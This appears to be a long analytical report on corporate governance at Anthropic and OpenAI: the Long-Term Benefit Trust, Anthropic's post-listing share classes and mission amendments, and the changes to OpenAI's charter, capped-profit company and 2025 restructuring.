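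The 75% board requirement added protection, which became strong once the Trust elected most of the directors. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post wondered how stockholders could call a vote against the Trust if the Trust's directors didn't want one, and guessed that the bylaws might explain it. But Stein-Perlman noted that a board that can block changes to the certificate may have no say over changes to the trust agreement. He couldn't read that agreement, but expected most of the stockholders' power over the Trust to come from it.

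Under earlier versions of the certificate, the Trust's board majority was also too small to approve some matters alone. According to loops, these matters, listed in a private agreement with investors, needed the approval of either the director elected by preferred stockholders or 61% of the directors, and three directors out of five are only 60%.

By October 2026 the board had seven seats, four of them for directors elected by the Trust. One of the four had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May, which left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by other stockholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The Trust's directors couldn't outvote the others until the Trust filled the empty seat.

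The Trust still had the right to fill that seat, but it had been slow to make appointments before. It was supposed to elect its first director in autumn 2023, but Anthropic didn't announce Kreps's election until May 2024. Two of the original five trustees, Jason Matheny and Paul Christiano, left in December 2023 and April 2024, and Stein-Perlman complained later in 2024 that the Trust had replaced neither. A high amendment threshold protects the trustees' powers from stockholders but doesn't ensure that the trustees use them.

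The Trust could fairly be called "powerless" in its first year, when it could elect one of five directors and its opponents needed only simple majorities of three groups. Judging by the certificate alone, that word is too strong for the period after November 2024, but private agreements could still have weakened the Trust's position. According to loops, the Trust appeared to be a party to an unpublished "Voting Agreement", which might have restricted whom it could elect.

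### Who can enforce the trust agreement

One clause lets the company and some long-term stockholders enforce the trust agreement. Stein-Perlman also worried that stockholders could use it to get around the trustees without reaching the supermajority. Someone later told him the clause was normal under Delaware law and mattered only if the trustees broke the rules. He welcomed the explanation but hadn't verified it.

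It fits the usual meaning of enforcement. Enforcing an agreement means asking a court to hold the trustees to its existing terms, whereas an amendment changes the terms. Even so, a group of stockholders might claim that the trustees had neglected their financial interests, because the Trust's terms require the trustees to use their powers to ensure that Anthropic responsibly balances those interests with its public benefit purpose and the interests of people it affects. Another commenter asked whether the trustees had a positive duty to make sure the company earned a profit, which the published descriptions don't settle.

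The company is less likely to sue, because its directors would normally decide whether to, and the trustees elect most of them. The long-term stockholders are therefore the most plausible enforcers. They could also sue if trustees ignored the mission, but they would have little financial reason to. Morley and colleagues mention no enforcer who represents the public.

### The purpose that Anthropic did change

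Anthropic has rewritten its purpose once, replacing the 2021 wording about humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement" with "the long term benefit of humanity". Willison noticed the change in February 2026 in copies of Anthropic's certificates of incorporation that Stein-Perlman had collected. OpenAI's nonprofit must report its mission to the US tax authority every year, but Anthropic has no such duty, so people had to compare certificates to find the change.

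Under §242, the directors and holders of a majority of the voting stock had to approve the new wording. Any group of investors with a separate vote on amendments under the 2021 certificate would also have had to agree. Nobody outside the company had to approve the change, although the sentence was about what Anthropic would do for humanity. The certificates don't show how anyone voted.

The new wording is probably no weaker. "Benefit" covers more than cultural, social and technological improvement, and "long term" suggests that the purpose includes people not yet born. But it is also harder to show that a company has failed to pursue a broader purpose. Someone arguing that Anthropic had neglected the cultural improvement of humanity could cite those words in the 2021 certificate, but the new wording no longer includes them.

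The 85% threshold might not prevent another rewording. According to Stein-Perlman's account of the 2024 certificate, the threshold and the 75% board vote applied to the articles on Class T stock and amendments. The company's purpose was in a different article, so unless another provision protected it, a majority of the directors and a majority of the voting stock could have changed it. The directors elected by the Trust were the purpose's main protection, because they could refuse to propose an amendment.

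## Who can change Anthropic's mission now that it is listed

Since November 2026, Anthropic's seven co-founders have together controlled just over half of the general stockholder vote, so together they can block any change to the company's purpose in that vote. They probably can't change the purpose alone, because the board has to propose an amendment. The Long-Term Benefit Trust alone elects three of the seven directors and shares control of a fourth seat with a board committee. In a dispute between the founders and the Trust, the director in the fourth seat could decide whether the purpose changes.

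### The share classes after the listing

Anthropic's public offering of 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each closed on 20 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Each Class A share has one vote, but all the Class A shares together have only 49.9% of the general vote. The other 50.1% belongs to a single Class F share, which Anthropic issued to the co-founders' company, Founder LLC. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that new stock can't dilute that percentage. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a stockholder vote.

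The founders' control depends on at least four of the seven agreeing on how to vote the Class F share. Otherwise, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes. For example, if three founders support a proposal, three oppose it and one is undecided, while 60% of the Class A votes are in favour, then 60% of the Class F votes also go in favour and the proposal gets 60% overall.

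A founder's say over the Class F share doesn't depend on how much stock they own. Each founder had about 240 million Class A shares before the listing and has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. Lichtenberg notes that a founder could give away 98% and still have that say.

Many of the largest investors hold Anthropic's Class N stock, which carries no general vote. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%, both in Class N. Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought more Class N stock in a $26 billion private sale alongside the offering. Anthropic also put about 5% of the company into its own Public Benefit Fund as Class N stock. At least a third of the company's stock therefore has no general vote. If Amazon sold its shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they would become Class A shares and gain votes, but those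 votes would come out of the 49.9% and leave the founders' share of the vote unchanged.

Investors without votes can still influence Anthropic through contracts. Google, for example, can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo. That gives Anthropic a reason to keep growing, whatever its certificate of incorporation requires. Zinner cautions that the existence of such rights isn't evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

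### The seventh director

The Trust has had the right to elect four of the seven directors since February 2026, according to Zinner, but it elects only three of them alone. It nominates the fourth, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, the Associated Press reported. Stockholders elect the remaining three in a general vote, which the founders can decide with their 50.1%.

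The Associated Press expected the founders to control the nominating committee, which limits the Trust's control of Anthropic's board. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on such a committee but exempts "controlled companies", and Anthropic qualifies because the Trust has power over its board. The company is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on the committee, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL.

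If the Trust's three directors disagree with the three elected by stockholders, the seventh director has the deciding vote. If the committee and the Trust cannot agree on a seventh director, the seat stays empty. Before the listing, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could usually break a tie. If the listed company has kept that rule, an empty seat favours the founders, and the committee has less reason to compromise.

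Directors don't always vote with the people who elected them. Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor, told the Associated Press that the Trust "cannot determine the everyday decisions" of its directors or of Anthropic's managers. If the Trust disagrees with them, it has to go to the trouble of removing directors, and it may not be able to remove a majority. The founders have similarly limited control over the three directors they can elect.

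The committee has less power over who becomes a trustee. The existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, and they only have to give the committee advance notice; the committee has no vote. Trustees serve one-year terms and can serve any number of them.

### Who must agree to each change

This table combines the voting structure in the prospectus with Delaware's default rules and the last known rules from before the listing. The listed company's exact amendment clauses are unconfirmed, so the last column lists what to check in the certificate and the trust agreement.

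| Change | Who must agree, on the best available account | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Amend the stated purpose | A majority of the board and a majority of the general vote. The founders' company can supply the second by itself. | Whether the certificate requires a supermajority or the Trust's consent |
| (b) Amend or end the trust agreement | The trustees and the stockholders, or a supermajority of stockholders without the trustees | Whether the supermajority route survives, its size, and whether employees have a vote |
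| (c) Convert or cancel Class T stock | The Trust and a supermajority of several classes of stock | Which classes vote now, and whether the Trust's consent is also necessary in a merger |
| (d) Give up PBC status | The same as for (a) | The same as for (a) |

**Purpose and PBC status.** Under Delaware's default rules, the Trust has no separate vote on changing Anthropic's purpose or ending its PBC status, since neither change takes away the special rights of its Class T stock. Its protection is its influence over the board. If all seven directors vote, the founders need four votes, so they need the support of the seventh director or one of the Trust's three.

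Dario and Daniela Amodei are both founders and directors. With two other founders they could direct the Class F share, and with two other directors they would have a majority of the board. As few as six people could therefore rewrite the purpose, if the certificate adds no further requirement.

The 2023 rules allowed the trustees and the stockholders to change the trust agreement together. If the stockholders' approval requires only an ordinary majority of the general vote, the founders' company can now give it alone. The trustees and the founders could then rewrite the agreement without the approval of any outside investor. That would involve at most twelve people, five trustees and seven founders, and one trustee seat was vacant when Anthropic filed the final prospectus.

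The table gives the Class T rule from the September 2026 certificate. Even if the listed company had dropped that rule, §242(b)(2) would still give the Trust a class vote on any amendment that took away its right to elect directors.

Unless Anthropic's documents protect Class T in a merger, four directors and the founders' company could get around that vote by approving a merger that left the Trust out of the new certificate. Anthropic is less exposed than the fictional Larkfield to a conversion into another legal form, because it was formed before August 2022 and any restriction on mergers in its certificate should therefore cover conversions too.

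The Trust may also have a direct veto over some of these changes. Bilanz's German version of the Wall Street Journal article described the Trust as able to block important company decisions. If those decisions include mergers or changes to the purpose, the founders couldn't make them just by winning the seventh seat. The article appeared four days before the S-1, while the rules behind this power were still secret.

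### Whether the stockholder supermajority survives

Anthropic published the trust agreement with its S-1, according to Rijo's list of the exhibits, so outsiders can now read its terms instead of inferring them from the certificate. The relevant parts are the amendment clause and any definition of which votes count toward an amendment.

An override still seems to have existed in June 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported on a paper by Fried and Reiter that compares OpenAI and Anthropic. Fried and Reiter argue that one key difference is that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors can terminate the Trust. This fits the lawyers' 2023 description of a "failsafe" and loops's conclusion that any override had to be outside the certificate. But the paper describes Anthropic while it was still private.

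At least part of the old rule must have changed. One of its two paths required separate votes by the founders and two groups of preferred stockholders. The S-1 describes five classes of common stock and no role for preferred stock after the listing. Investors' preferred shares usually become common shares when a company lists, which would leave the two preferred groups with no preferred stock to vote.

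If Anthropic kept only the single vote, the Trust is safer from investors than before, because the separate votes could succeed with a smaller share of the total. If it replaced the separate votes with a new route, who the new voters are matters more than the 85% figure. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, found that changes to the structure need "substantial agreement from a variety of parties", which fits either possibility.

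### The vote arithmetic

An 85% threshold would have a different effect now that one share has 50.1% of the vote. This table shows how much support the founders' company would need from Class A holders under four thresholds, assuming the Class F share counts and the founders agree on how to vote it.

| Threshold, as a share of all general votes | Class A votes the founders' company needs | Class A votes that can block it |
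|---|---|---|
| Majority | None | Class A holders cannot block |
| Two thirds | 33.2% | More than 66.8% |
| 75% | 49.9% | More than 50.1% |
| 85% | 69.9% | More than 30.1% |

In the last row, the founders' company has 50.1 points. The other 34.9 it needs to reach 85 are about 70% of the 49.9 points that Class A holders have. Even if all Class A holders agree, they can't pass anything without the founders.

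Low turnout makes the 85% threshold harder to reach if it applies to all outstanding votes. If 80% of the Class A shares were voted, the founders would need about 87% of those shares to vote in favor. If fewer than 70% were voted, the proposal would fail even if all of them were in favor.

The founders also own Class A stock, so they hold more than 50.1% of the general vote. Their seven holdings of about 240 million shares each total roughly 1.7 billion. The Public Benefit Fund's 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, which implies a total of around 17 billion shares, of which at most two thirds are Class A. On this rough estimate, the founders own at least a seventh of the Class A stock and hold about 57% of the general vote. To reach 85%, they would need about 65% of the remaining votes instead of 70%.

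Giving their shares to charity should gradually reduce this extra voting power, but may not always do so. Rijo reports that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities.

Whether the Class F share counts depends on how the current documents define the vote. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes the old definition, which covered shares "entitled to vote generally" and left out Class T. The Class F share votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, so it would count under the old wording. But that wording is older than Class F, and Anthropic may have changed it.

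If the current definition leaves out Class F, the founders would have only their Class A votes. On the same rough estimate, they would need about 82% of the other Class A votes to reach 85%, and their own shares would be close to the 15% they would have to exceed to block a change. The override would then depend on outside investors, whereas with Class F included it can never succeed against the founders' wishes.

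### What the employees can vote on

The S-1 gives the employees' Class E stock a vote "only on certain limited matters". After reading the filing, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders will largely run Anthropic through their Class F share, and that "with the employees they can overrule" the Trust.

An employee vote would most likely concern the seventh director. The Trust and the nominating committee both have a say over this seat, so the rules need a way to settle disagreements. The mechanism that best fits Mowshowitz's conclusion would let the committee put this director's appointment or removal to a vote of the Class E holders. The details are unconfirmed, and the Associated Press mentions only the committee's consent, not an employee vote.

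If the mechanism works this way, Mowshowitz is right about control of the board. The founders can elect three directors with the Class F share, and the employees could give them a fourth. Those four could outvote the Trust's three directors on when to release a model, how much to spend on safety research or whether to accept a merger. Under Delaware's default rules, the four could also propose a new purpose for Anthropic, which the founders' company could approve by itself.

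Even if the Trust's directors were outvoted, the trustees would keep their positions and could go on electing three directors. To change the trust agreement without the trustees, the founders would need an override clause. If that clause requires 85% of the general vote, the founders and employees probably can't reach that threshold without outside investors, because Class E stock adds nothing to a general vote. Mowshowitz's claim would be true of abolishing the Trust only if Anthropic had given employees a special vote in the override. That would be a large change from the 2023 design, which relied on a supermajority that included investors.

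An employee vote would limit the founders as well as the Trust, since the founders would have to persuade people who work on the technology and may have joined because of the mission. But employees depend on the founders for their jobs, and many may own stock whose value would fall if the Trust held back a product. At OpenAI in November 2023, an employee revolt and pressure from investors brought Sam Altman back as chief executive four days after the board dismissed him. Anthropic's founders might get similar support in an open dispute with the trustees.

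### When Class F or Class T ends

The Class F share ends once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days, so at least five must leave first. If only three remain and decisions still take a majority of members, two people could control 50.1% of the general vote.

After that, Class A holders will have the whole general vote and will elect the three directors the founders can elect now. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from then on. A change of purpose would need a majority of the board and, by default, a majority of the outstanding Class A votes. The Trust would no longer have to worry about founders who want to weaken the mission, but it could no longer rely on them to veto proposals from investors.

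When Class F ends, the directors will also be divided into three groups of similar size that serve three-year terms, KSL reports. A staggered board like this slows a takeover because a buyer can't replace all the directors at one annual meeting. But removing a director from a staggered board normally requires cause, so unless the certificate makes an exception for Class T, the Trust could find it harder to dismiss its own directors just when its control of the board matters most.

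Class T has no expiry date, and the Trust can't sell its share. But Anthropic has planned for the share ending or passing to someone else, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Even if the new holder weren't bound by the mission, the directors would still be legally required to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose, though this wouldn't prevent a later amendment to that purpose.

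The mission would be most vulnerable to change if Class T ended while the founders still had Class F. Unless the certificate assigned the Trust's seats to someone else, the founders could elect the whole board. Under the default rules, they could then in practice release Anthropic from its commitment, because their directors could propose a new purpose and their company could approve it. If both classes had ended, a majority of Class A holders and a board they elected could do the same, though the directors' staggered terms would slow them down.

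### Who approved the structure

The founders had no extra voting power before the listing. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August 2026 that Anthropic wanted to help insulate the founders from outside stockholder pressure. By September, Anthropic was asking stockholders to approve a structure that would give the founders collective control over most corporate matters, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

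Anthropic later issued the Class F share, so the proposal must have passed. §242 required the board and holders of a majority of the voting stock to approve the new certificate. Amazon and Google had no general vote. How the other stockholders voted is unconfirmed.

The Trust probably had a say too. If the old 75% board requirement was still in force and the new certificate changed the articles it covered, at least two of the Trust's three sitting directors had to agree. The Trust would also have had a separate vote if the nominating committee rule was new and reduced its control over the seventh director, so the trustees may have consented to a limit on their own power.

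People who bought Class A shares in November had no vote on the structure, but they could read about it before they invested. People outside the company also had no vote, and they could not choose whether its technology would affect them.

### What governance scholars think

Extra votes for founders are common in technology companies. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Large investors have long opposed such structures because they make managers less accountable. Anthropic defends its own version by arguing that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Founder control does protect the purpose from stockholders who care only about profit, but the Trust has to protect it if the founders change their minds.

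Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, told Stokel-Walker that Anthropic's structure was "one of the most interesting corporate governance experiments" he had seen. He also called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' involvement in selecting the first trustees could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. He said he had seen nothing in the prospectus that expressly gives the board the final decision on matters such as whether to release a dangerous model.

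Anthropic intends the Trust to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The four trustees in October 2026 were the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body. Trustees with these backgrounds may be well placed to notice if the founders abuse their power, but they will probably depend on others to tell them whether a model is safe.

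Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's model to OpenAI's, though they don't conclude that Anthropic has solved the conflict between mission and investors. An investor override is easier to defend if the main danger is a small group of trustees whom nobody can remove, but harder if it is commercial pressure, since the people voting on whether to end the Trust would be those with the most to gain from ending it.

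Gadinis sees transparency as another source of discipline, because a listed company has to answer more questions from investors and the public. He thinks this could be as powerful as the other mechanisms in Anthropic's structure. But Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when public benefit becomes costly. In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) and Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor who studies stakeholder governance and unequal voting rights, discussed what would make a commitment to safety precautions last even when it starkly conflicts with profit.

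## What OpenAI's nonprofit board could change by itself

OpenAI's nonprofit has no stockholders, so its directors could rewrite its purpose themselves, whereas changing Anthropic's purpose takes votes by both the board and the stockholders. The directors also chose their own successors. Charity law limited their power to rewrite the purpose, but it protected the nonprofit's assets better than it protected the wording of that purpose.

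### Directors who vote twice

Under Delaware's default rule, a majority of a nonprofit's directors can amend its certificate unless the certificate gives members a vote. OpenAI's nonprofit has members who approve amendments, but its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 states that the members are the directors serving at the time. The same people therefore propose amendments as directors and approve them as members. As members they also elect the directors, so no outsider can vote them out.

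OpenAI's nonprofit had only three directors at the end of 2023, after the November dispute over Sam Altman's dismissal as chief executive. If its documents required only a majority, two directors could have rewritten its purpose. A year later it had nine directors, and the same change would have taken five.

Any new purpose the board chose had to be charitable for the nonprofit to keep its tax exemption. This requirement ruled out a purpose such as enriching the directors, but it allowed a switch from AI to cancer research.

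Assets that a charity already owns are harder to redirect. California courts treat them as held in trust for the purposes the charity had when it received them. In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), a charity that had always run a hospital wanted to lease out the building and spend the rent on clinics. The court did not allow it to stop running a hospital, even though clinics are also charitable. A board can therefore adopt a new purpose only for future donations.

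In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations made this kind of argument to the California Attorney General, claiming that a charitable trust covered everything OpenAI's nonprofit owned. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) answered that, even if this was true, the nonprofit's main asset was its stake in the business, and nobody had diverted that stake to private use. The response does not discuss whether California or Delaware law applied.

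The attorney general is the main enforcer of these limits. Elon Musk, an early donor, applied for "relator status", which would have let him sue on the state's behalf, but the California Attorney General's office refused. Musk also sued in his own name, and in May 2025 the parties were still litigating whether his donations had created an enforceable charitable trust.

### How the wording changed

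OpenAI's first certificate of incorporation, from December 2015, gave the nonprofit the purpose of funding research, development and distribution of AI technology. It also committed the nonprofit to seek to open-source its technology when applicable. By 2020, a restated certificate had replaced this purpose with one about artificial general intelligence (AGI) and no longer mentioned open source.

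Gioino counted six rewordings in the nonprofit's tax returns. The table lists the three that matter most for OpenAI's commitments, and the change to the certificate.

| Document | Old words | New words | Who approved the change | How the public could find out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate, by 2020 | "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable" | "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" | The directors, who are also the members | By ordering a copy from Delaware |
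| Tax return for 2018 | "openly share our plans and capabilities" | None | Unconfirmed | By reading the return |
| Tax return for 2022 | "benefits humanity" | "safely benefits humanity" | Unconfirmed | By reading the return |
| Tax return for 2024 | "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" | "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" | The board's audit committee | By reading the return |

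The change to the certificate was the most important legally. The old clause described an activity and a way of sharing the results, while the new one describes an outcome and leaves the method to the directors. Directors who want to keep a model secret no longer need a reason why open source is not "applicable"; they only need to believe that secrecy is better for humanity.

In their 2025 response, OpenAI's lawyers wrote that the founders had adopted the AGI mission when they started OpenAI in 2015. But the first certificate does not mention AGI, and the lawyers cited the 2018 OpenAI Charter for the mission's wording.

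According to the online digest Rosa Del Mar (2026), OpenAI's 2016 tax return described a goal of advancing digital intelligence for humanity's benefit, and its 2018 return dropped the language about building AI as part of a larger community. By 2023, OpenAI wrote of building "general-purpose artificial intelligence" instead of advancing digital intelligence.

The removal of "safely" from the 2024 return attracted much more attention. OpenAI had added the word only two years earlier, in the return for 2022, although Fortune (2026) reported that it had been in every earlier return. The 2024 return also dropped a sentence about developing "safe AI technology" and distributing its benefits "as widely and evenly" as possible.

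Altman signed that return on 17 November 2025, three weeks after OpenAI completed its restructuring. The return covers 2024, but by the time he signed it OpenAI had a new structure and new investors' rights to describe. The audit committee, made up only of independent directors, approved the return before the whole board received it. OpenAI disclosed the new wording, as the law requires, but that did not make it widely known. In an article carried by Claims Journal (2026), Alnoor Ebrahim described coming across the change while reviewing the return.

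Changing the mission statement on a tax return does not amend the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 reworded the mission but reported only one change to the governing documents, the nonprofit's new name. The new wording matches the purpose that had been in the certificate for years, so OpenAI could fairly say that it had corrected the return. The old phrase "safely benefits humanity" still appears later in the return, in a passage about the board's Safety and Security Committee.

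The attorneys general of California and Delaware also treated safety as a requirement, telling the board in a September 2025 letter that safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" (quoted in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*). The omission probably did not change what the directors were legally required to do, though it may reveal something about OpenAI's priorities, and it removed a sentence that critics could quote.

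### The Charter and its "fiduciary duty"

OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, is a statement of principles on a website, not a certificate of incorporation, which lawyers often call a "charter". OpenAI wrote in it that people inside and outside the organisation had given feedback on the strategy, but did not record who approved the final text. The Charter has no amendment clause.

The most legal-sounding sentence in OpenAI's Charter is "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a lawyer, must put another person's interests first, and that person can normally sue a fiduciary who doesn't. But directors' fiduciary duties come from company and charity law, and a statement on a website doesn't give members of the public the right to sue.

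An attorney general could make some use of the sentence, because the nonprofit's directors have a legal duty to pursue its mission and the Charter is good evidence of what OpenAI has understood that mission to be. OpenAI's lawyers relied on the Charter when they explained the mission to the California Attorney General, so it would be awkward for them to argue later that the Charter is irrelevant.

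For some years the Charter also had contractual force. When OpenAI created its for-profit company in 2019, it announced that all investors and employees would sign agreements putting the company's obligation to the Charter ahead of their financial stakes. These agreements protected OpenAI against investors who might complain that it had put the Charter first, but they did much less to make OpenAI follow the Charter, because most of the signers would gain if the company made more money.

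The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, with its original commitments, but OpenAI had published a newer set of principles on 26 April. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) lists democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It repeats the mission but omits the fiduciary duty to humanity and the Charter's promise to help a rival that was close to building AGI, and it does not mention the Charter.

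Euronews (2026) compared the Charter with OpenAI's five new principles and saw less emphasis on AGI in the principles. In early June, OpenAI (2026) wrote in its public policy agenda that the new principles guide its work. OpenAI thus seems to have replaced the Charter in practice without withdrawing it.

Altman also promised that OpenAI would be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change". The new principles are public, so anyone can compare them with the old ones. But someone who read only the new text would not learn that OpenAI had promised to help a rival, or why that promise was missing.

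### The capped-profit company

The board's largest change before 2025 was to add a company under the nonprofit. By 2018 the directors had concluded that donations would never pay for the computing power OpenAI needed, so in 2019 the board created OpenAI, L.P., a business that could take money from investors and give employees a share of its profits. According to OpenAI's lawyers, GPT-3, released in 2020, took over 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1 had two years earlier.

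The directors tried to protect the mission in several ways. The nonprofit's board controlled the new business, which had the same mission as the nonprofit. OpenAI warned investors that the mission came before profit and that the business might never make any. The nonprofit transferred assets to the business in return for a stake that was fair according to an independent valuation.

OpenAI also limited how much investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in. The nonprofit would get whatever was left after investors and employees had reached their caps. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that if OpenAI succeeded, "all but a fraction is returned to the world".

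Nobody outside the organisation had to approve the change. The public learned about the new company from an announcement on 11 March 2019. OpenAI's lawyers also cite a report to the California Attorney General, but it dates from November 2020.

The mission stayed the same while the incentives of the people pursuing it changed. Researchers who had worked for a charity could now become rich if OpenAI's products sold well. The work also moved out of the nonprofit, which had one employee by 2024. The outside directors came to depend on the business for their fees. They received nothing in 2023, but in 2024 most of those who served the full year received about $140,000 each from companies in the for-profit group. The fees were modest for directors of such a large business, but they came from the business the directors were supposed to supervise on the charity's behalf.

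Throughout this period, OpenAI kept describing its mission to the tax authority as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". This was defensible as a statement about its legal duties, since it owed investors no profit. But it became less and less accurate as a description of OpenAI's situation, because OpenAI could not train its next models without persuading investors that they would make money.

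The cap also changed. In 2019 OpenAI said it expected later investors to have lower caps than the first ones. But in 2023 The Economist reported that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, enough to double it in about four years. The terms were in private agreements with investors, and the full schedule of caps is unconfirmed. OpenAI abolished the caps in its 2025 restructuring.

A cap of 100 times only matters if a company becomes enormously valuable. Obsolete therefore concludes from investors' efforts to remove the cap that they must have begun to think OpenAI could reach it. Altman said the capped structure had made sense when a single AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not in "a world of many great AGI companies".

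Investors also gained influence over the structure. OpenAI's lawyers told the California Attorney General that the capped-profit arrangement had deterred many potential investors, and that those who did invest had made their money conditional on changing it. In December 2024 the board announced a plan to turn the business into a public benefit corporation. The directors still had every formal power they had in 2019, but they now had to weigh keeping the structure against losing billions of dollars.

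### The promise to assist a rival

One commitment in the Charter is much more specific than the mission. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for safety precautions, so it committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. This promise has little protection, as the six-step procedure shows.

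1. **The words.** OpenAI would work out the details in "case-by-case agreements". It suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". It did not define "value-aligned" or "safety-conscious", or name anyone to judge whether a rival qualified.
2. **The document.** The promise is in a published policy, and neither the mission sentence nor the purpose in the nonprofit's certificate mentions it. AGORA, an independent archive of AI governance documents, keeps a copy, so OpenAI could not quietly edit the text without leaving evidence.
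3. **Who can amend it.** The Charter sets no procedure. Unless an internal rule requires a board vote, OpenAI's managers can change it by editing a web page.
4. **Who appoints them.** The company's board chooses its managers, and the nonprofit's board chooses the company's directors. The campaign site *OpenAI Report Card* counted 11 people on the nonprofit's board in October 2026, nine of whom were also directors of the company.
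5. **Side routes.** OpenAI can leave the promise in place and decide that no rival is safety-conscious enough, or that none is close enough to AGI. It could also argue that antitrust law forbids an agreement between competitors to stop competing.
6. **Who could sue.** The text is public, but probably nobody could enforce it directly. A rival that asked for help would have no contract to rely on. An attorney general could argue that breaking the promise betrayed the nonprofit's mission, but would have to show that helping the rival was the only reasonable way to pursue it.

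The most obvious candidate for OpenAI's help is Anthropic, whose founders present it as a company that puts safety first. But Murgia (2026), in *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, describes a deep schism between the two companies that has led to something like a race towards ever more powerful models. This is close to what OpenAI feared in 2018. OpenAI's promise to help applies only if the other project is close to building AGI "before we do", however, and two companies that are level can each claim it does not apply to them.

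OpenAI has moved towards a weaker kind of cooperation, in which companies discuss safety but can still compete on everything else. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, had described several weeks of engagement with both companies. This fits Altman's new principles, in which he foresees periods of collaboration with "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems.

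In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also praised commercial competition for driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power. The Charter would at some point require OpenAI to stop competing, but under the newer proposal it would keep competing and ask every competitor to accept the same limits.

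The new approach may be better for humanity, particularly if several companies are close to AGI and no single one is worth joining. But the Charter's commitment specifies an action and a condition and uses the words "we commit", so it is much closer to a real promise than the mission is. If OpenAI made that promise to humanity, finding a better plan gives OpenAI a reason to ask to be released from it, but does not release it. In practice, OpenAI's managers can release the company from the promise themselves, without deleting the page.

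## The approval of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring

OpenAI's nonprofit board created a for-profit business in 2019 without needing outside approval. To restructure that business in 2025, the board needed Microsoft's agreement and had to persuade the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to oppose the plan. The attorneys general accepted the restructuring in return for 20 commitments on who controls the new company, when it must put its mission before profit, and which changes it must report to the states in advance.

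### From the first plan to the final one

Under the plan OpenAI announced in December 2024, the nonprofit would have lost control. It would have become a significant stockholder in a PBC that ran all of OpenAI's business, and would have pursued charitable projects in fields such as health care, education and science. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) links the plan to SoftBank, an investor that had made new funding conditional on OpenAI replacing the capped-profit company.

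Not For Private Gain argued in an April 2025 open letter that OpenAI's mission was to make sure AGI benefits humanity, not to build it. On this view, the nonprofit's directors would violate their duty by giving up control over how OpenAI develops AGI.

On 5 May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. It told employees that it had made the decision after talking to civic leaders and the two attorneys general, but it still intended to abolish the profit caps. A week later, Not For Private Gain pointed out that the company might not put its mission first even if the nonprofit chose its directors, because the directors of a public benefit corporation normally have to balance its mission against stockholders' interests.

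OpenAI gave California notice of the final transaction on 10 and 13 October. The memorandum with the state is dated 27 October, and OpenAI completed the restructuring the next day. Microsoft could also have blocked it, according to Obsolete, but agreed in exchange for new partnership terms and a stake of about 27%. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) valued that stake at $135 billion and the nonprofit's at $130 billion.

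### Why two states had a say

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had a say in the restructuring because OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in the state and her office represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits. She opened a review in October 2024 after news of the planned conversion. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, she hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to analyse the transaction.

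California law also covers charities from other states if they do business or hold assets in California. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust* cites court decisions on this point and argues that OpenAI built up its charitable assets in California and had little or no contact with Delaware.

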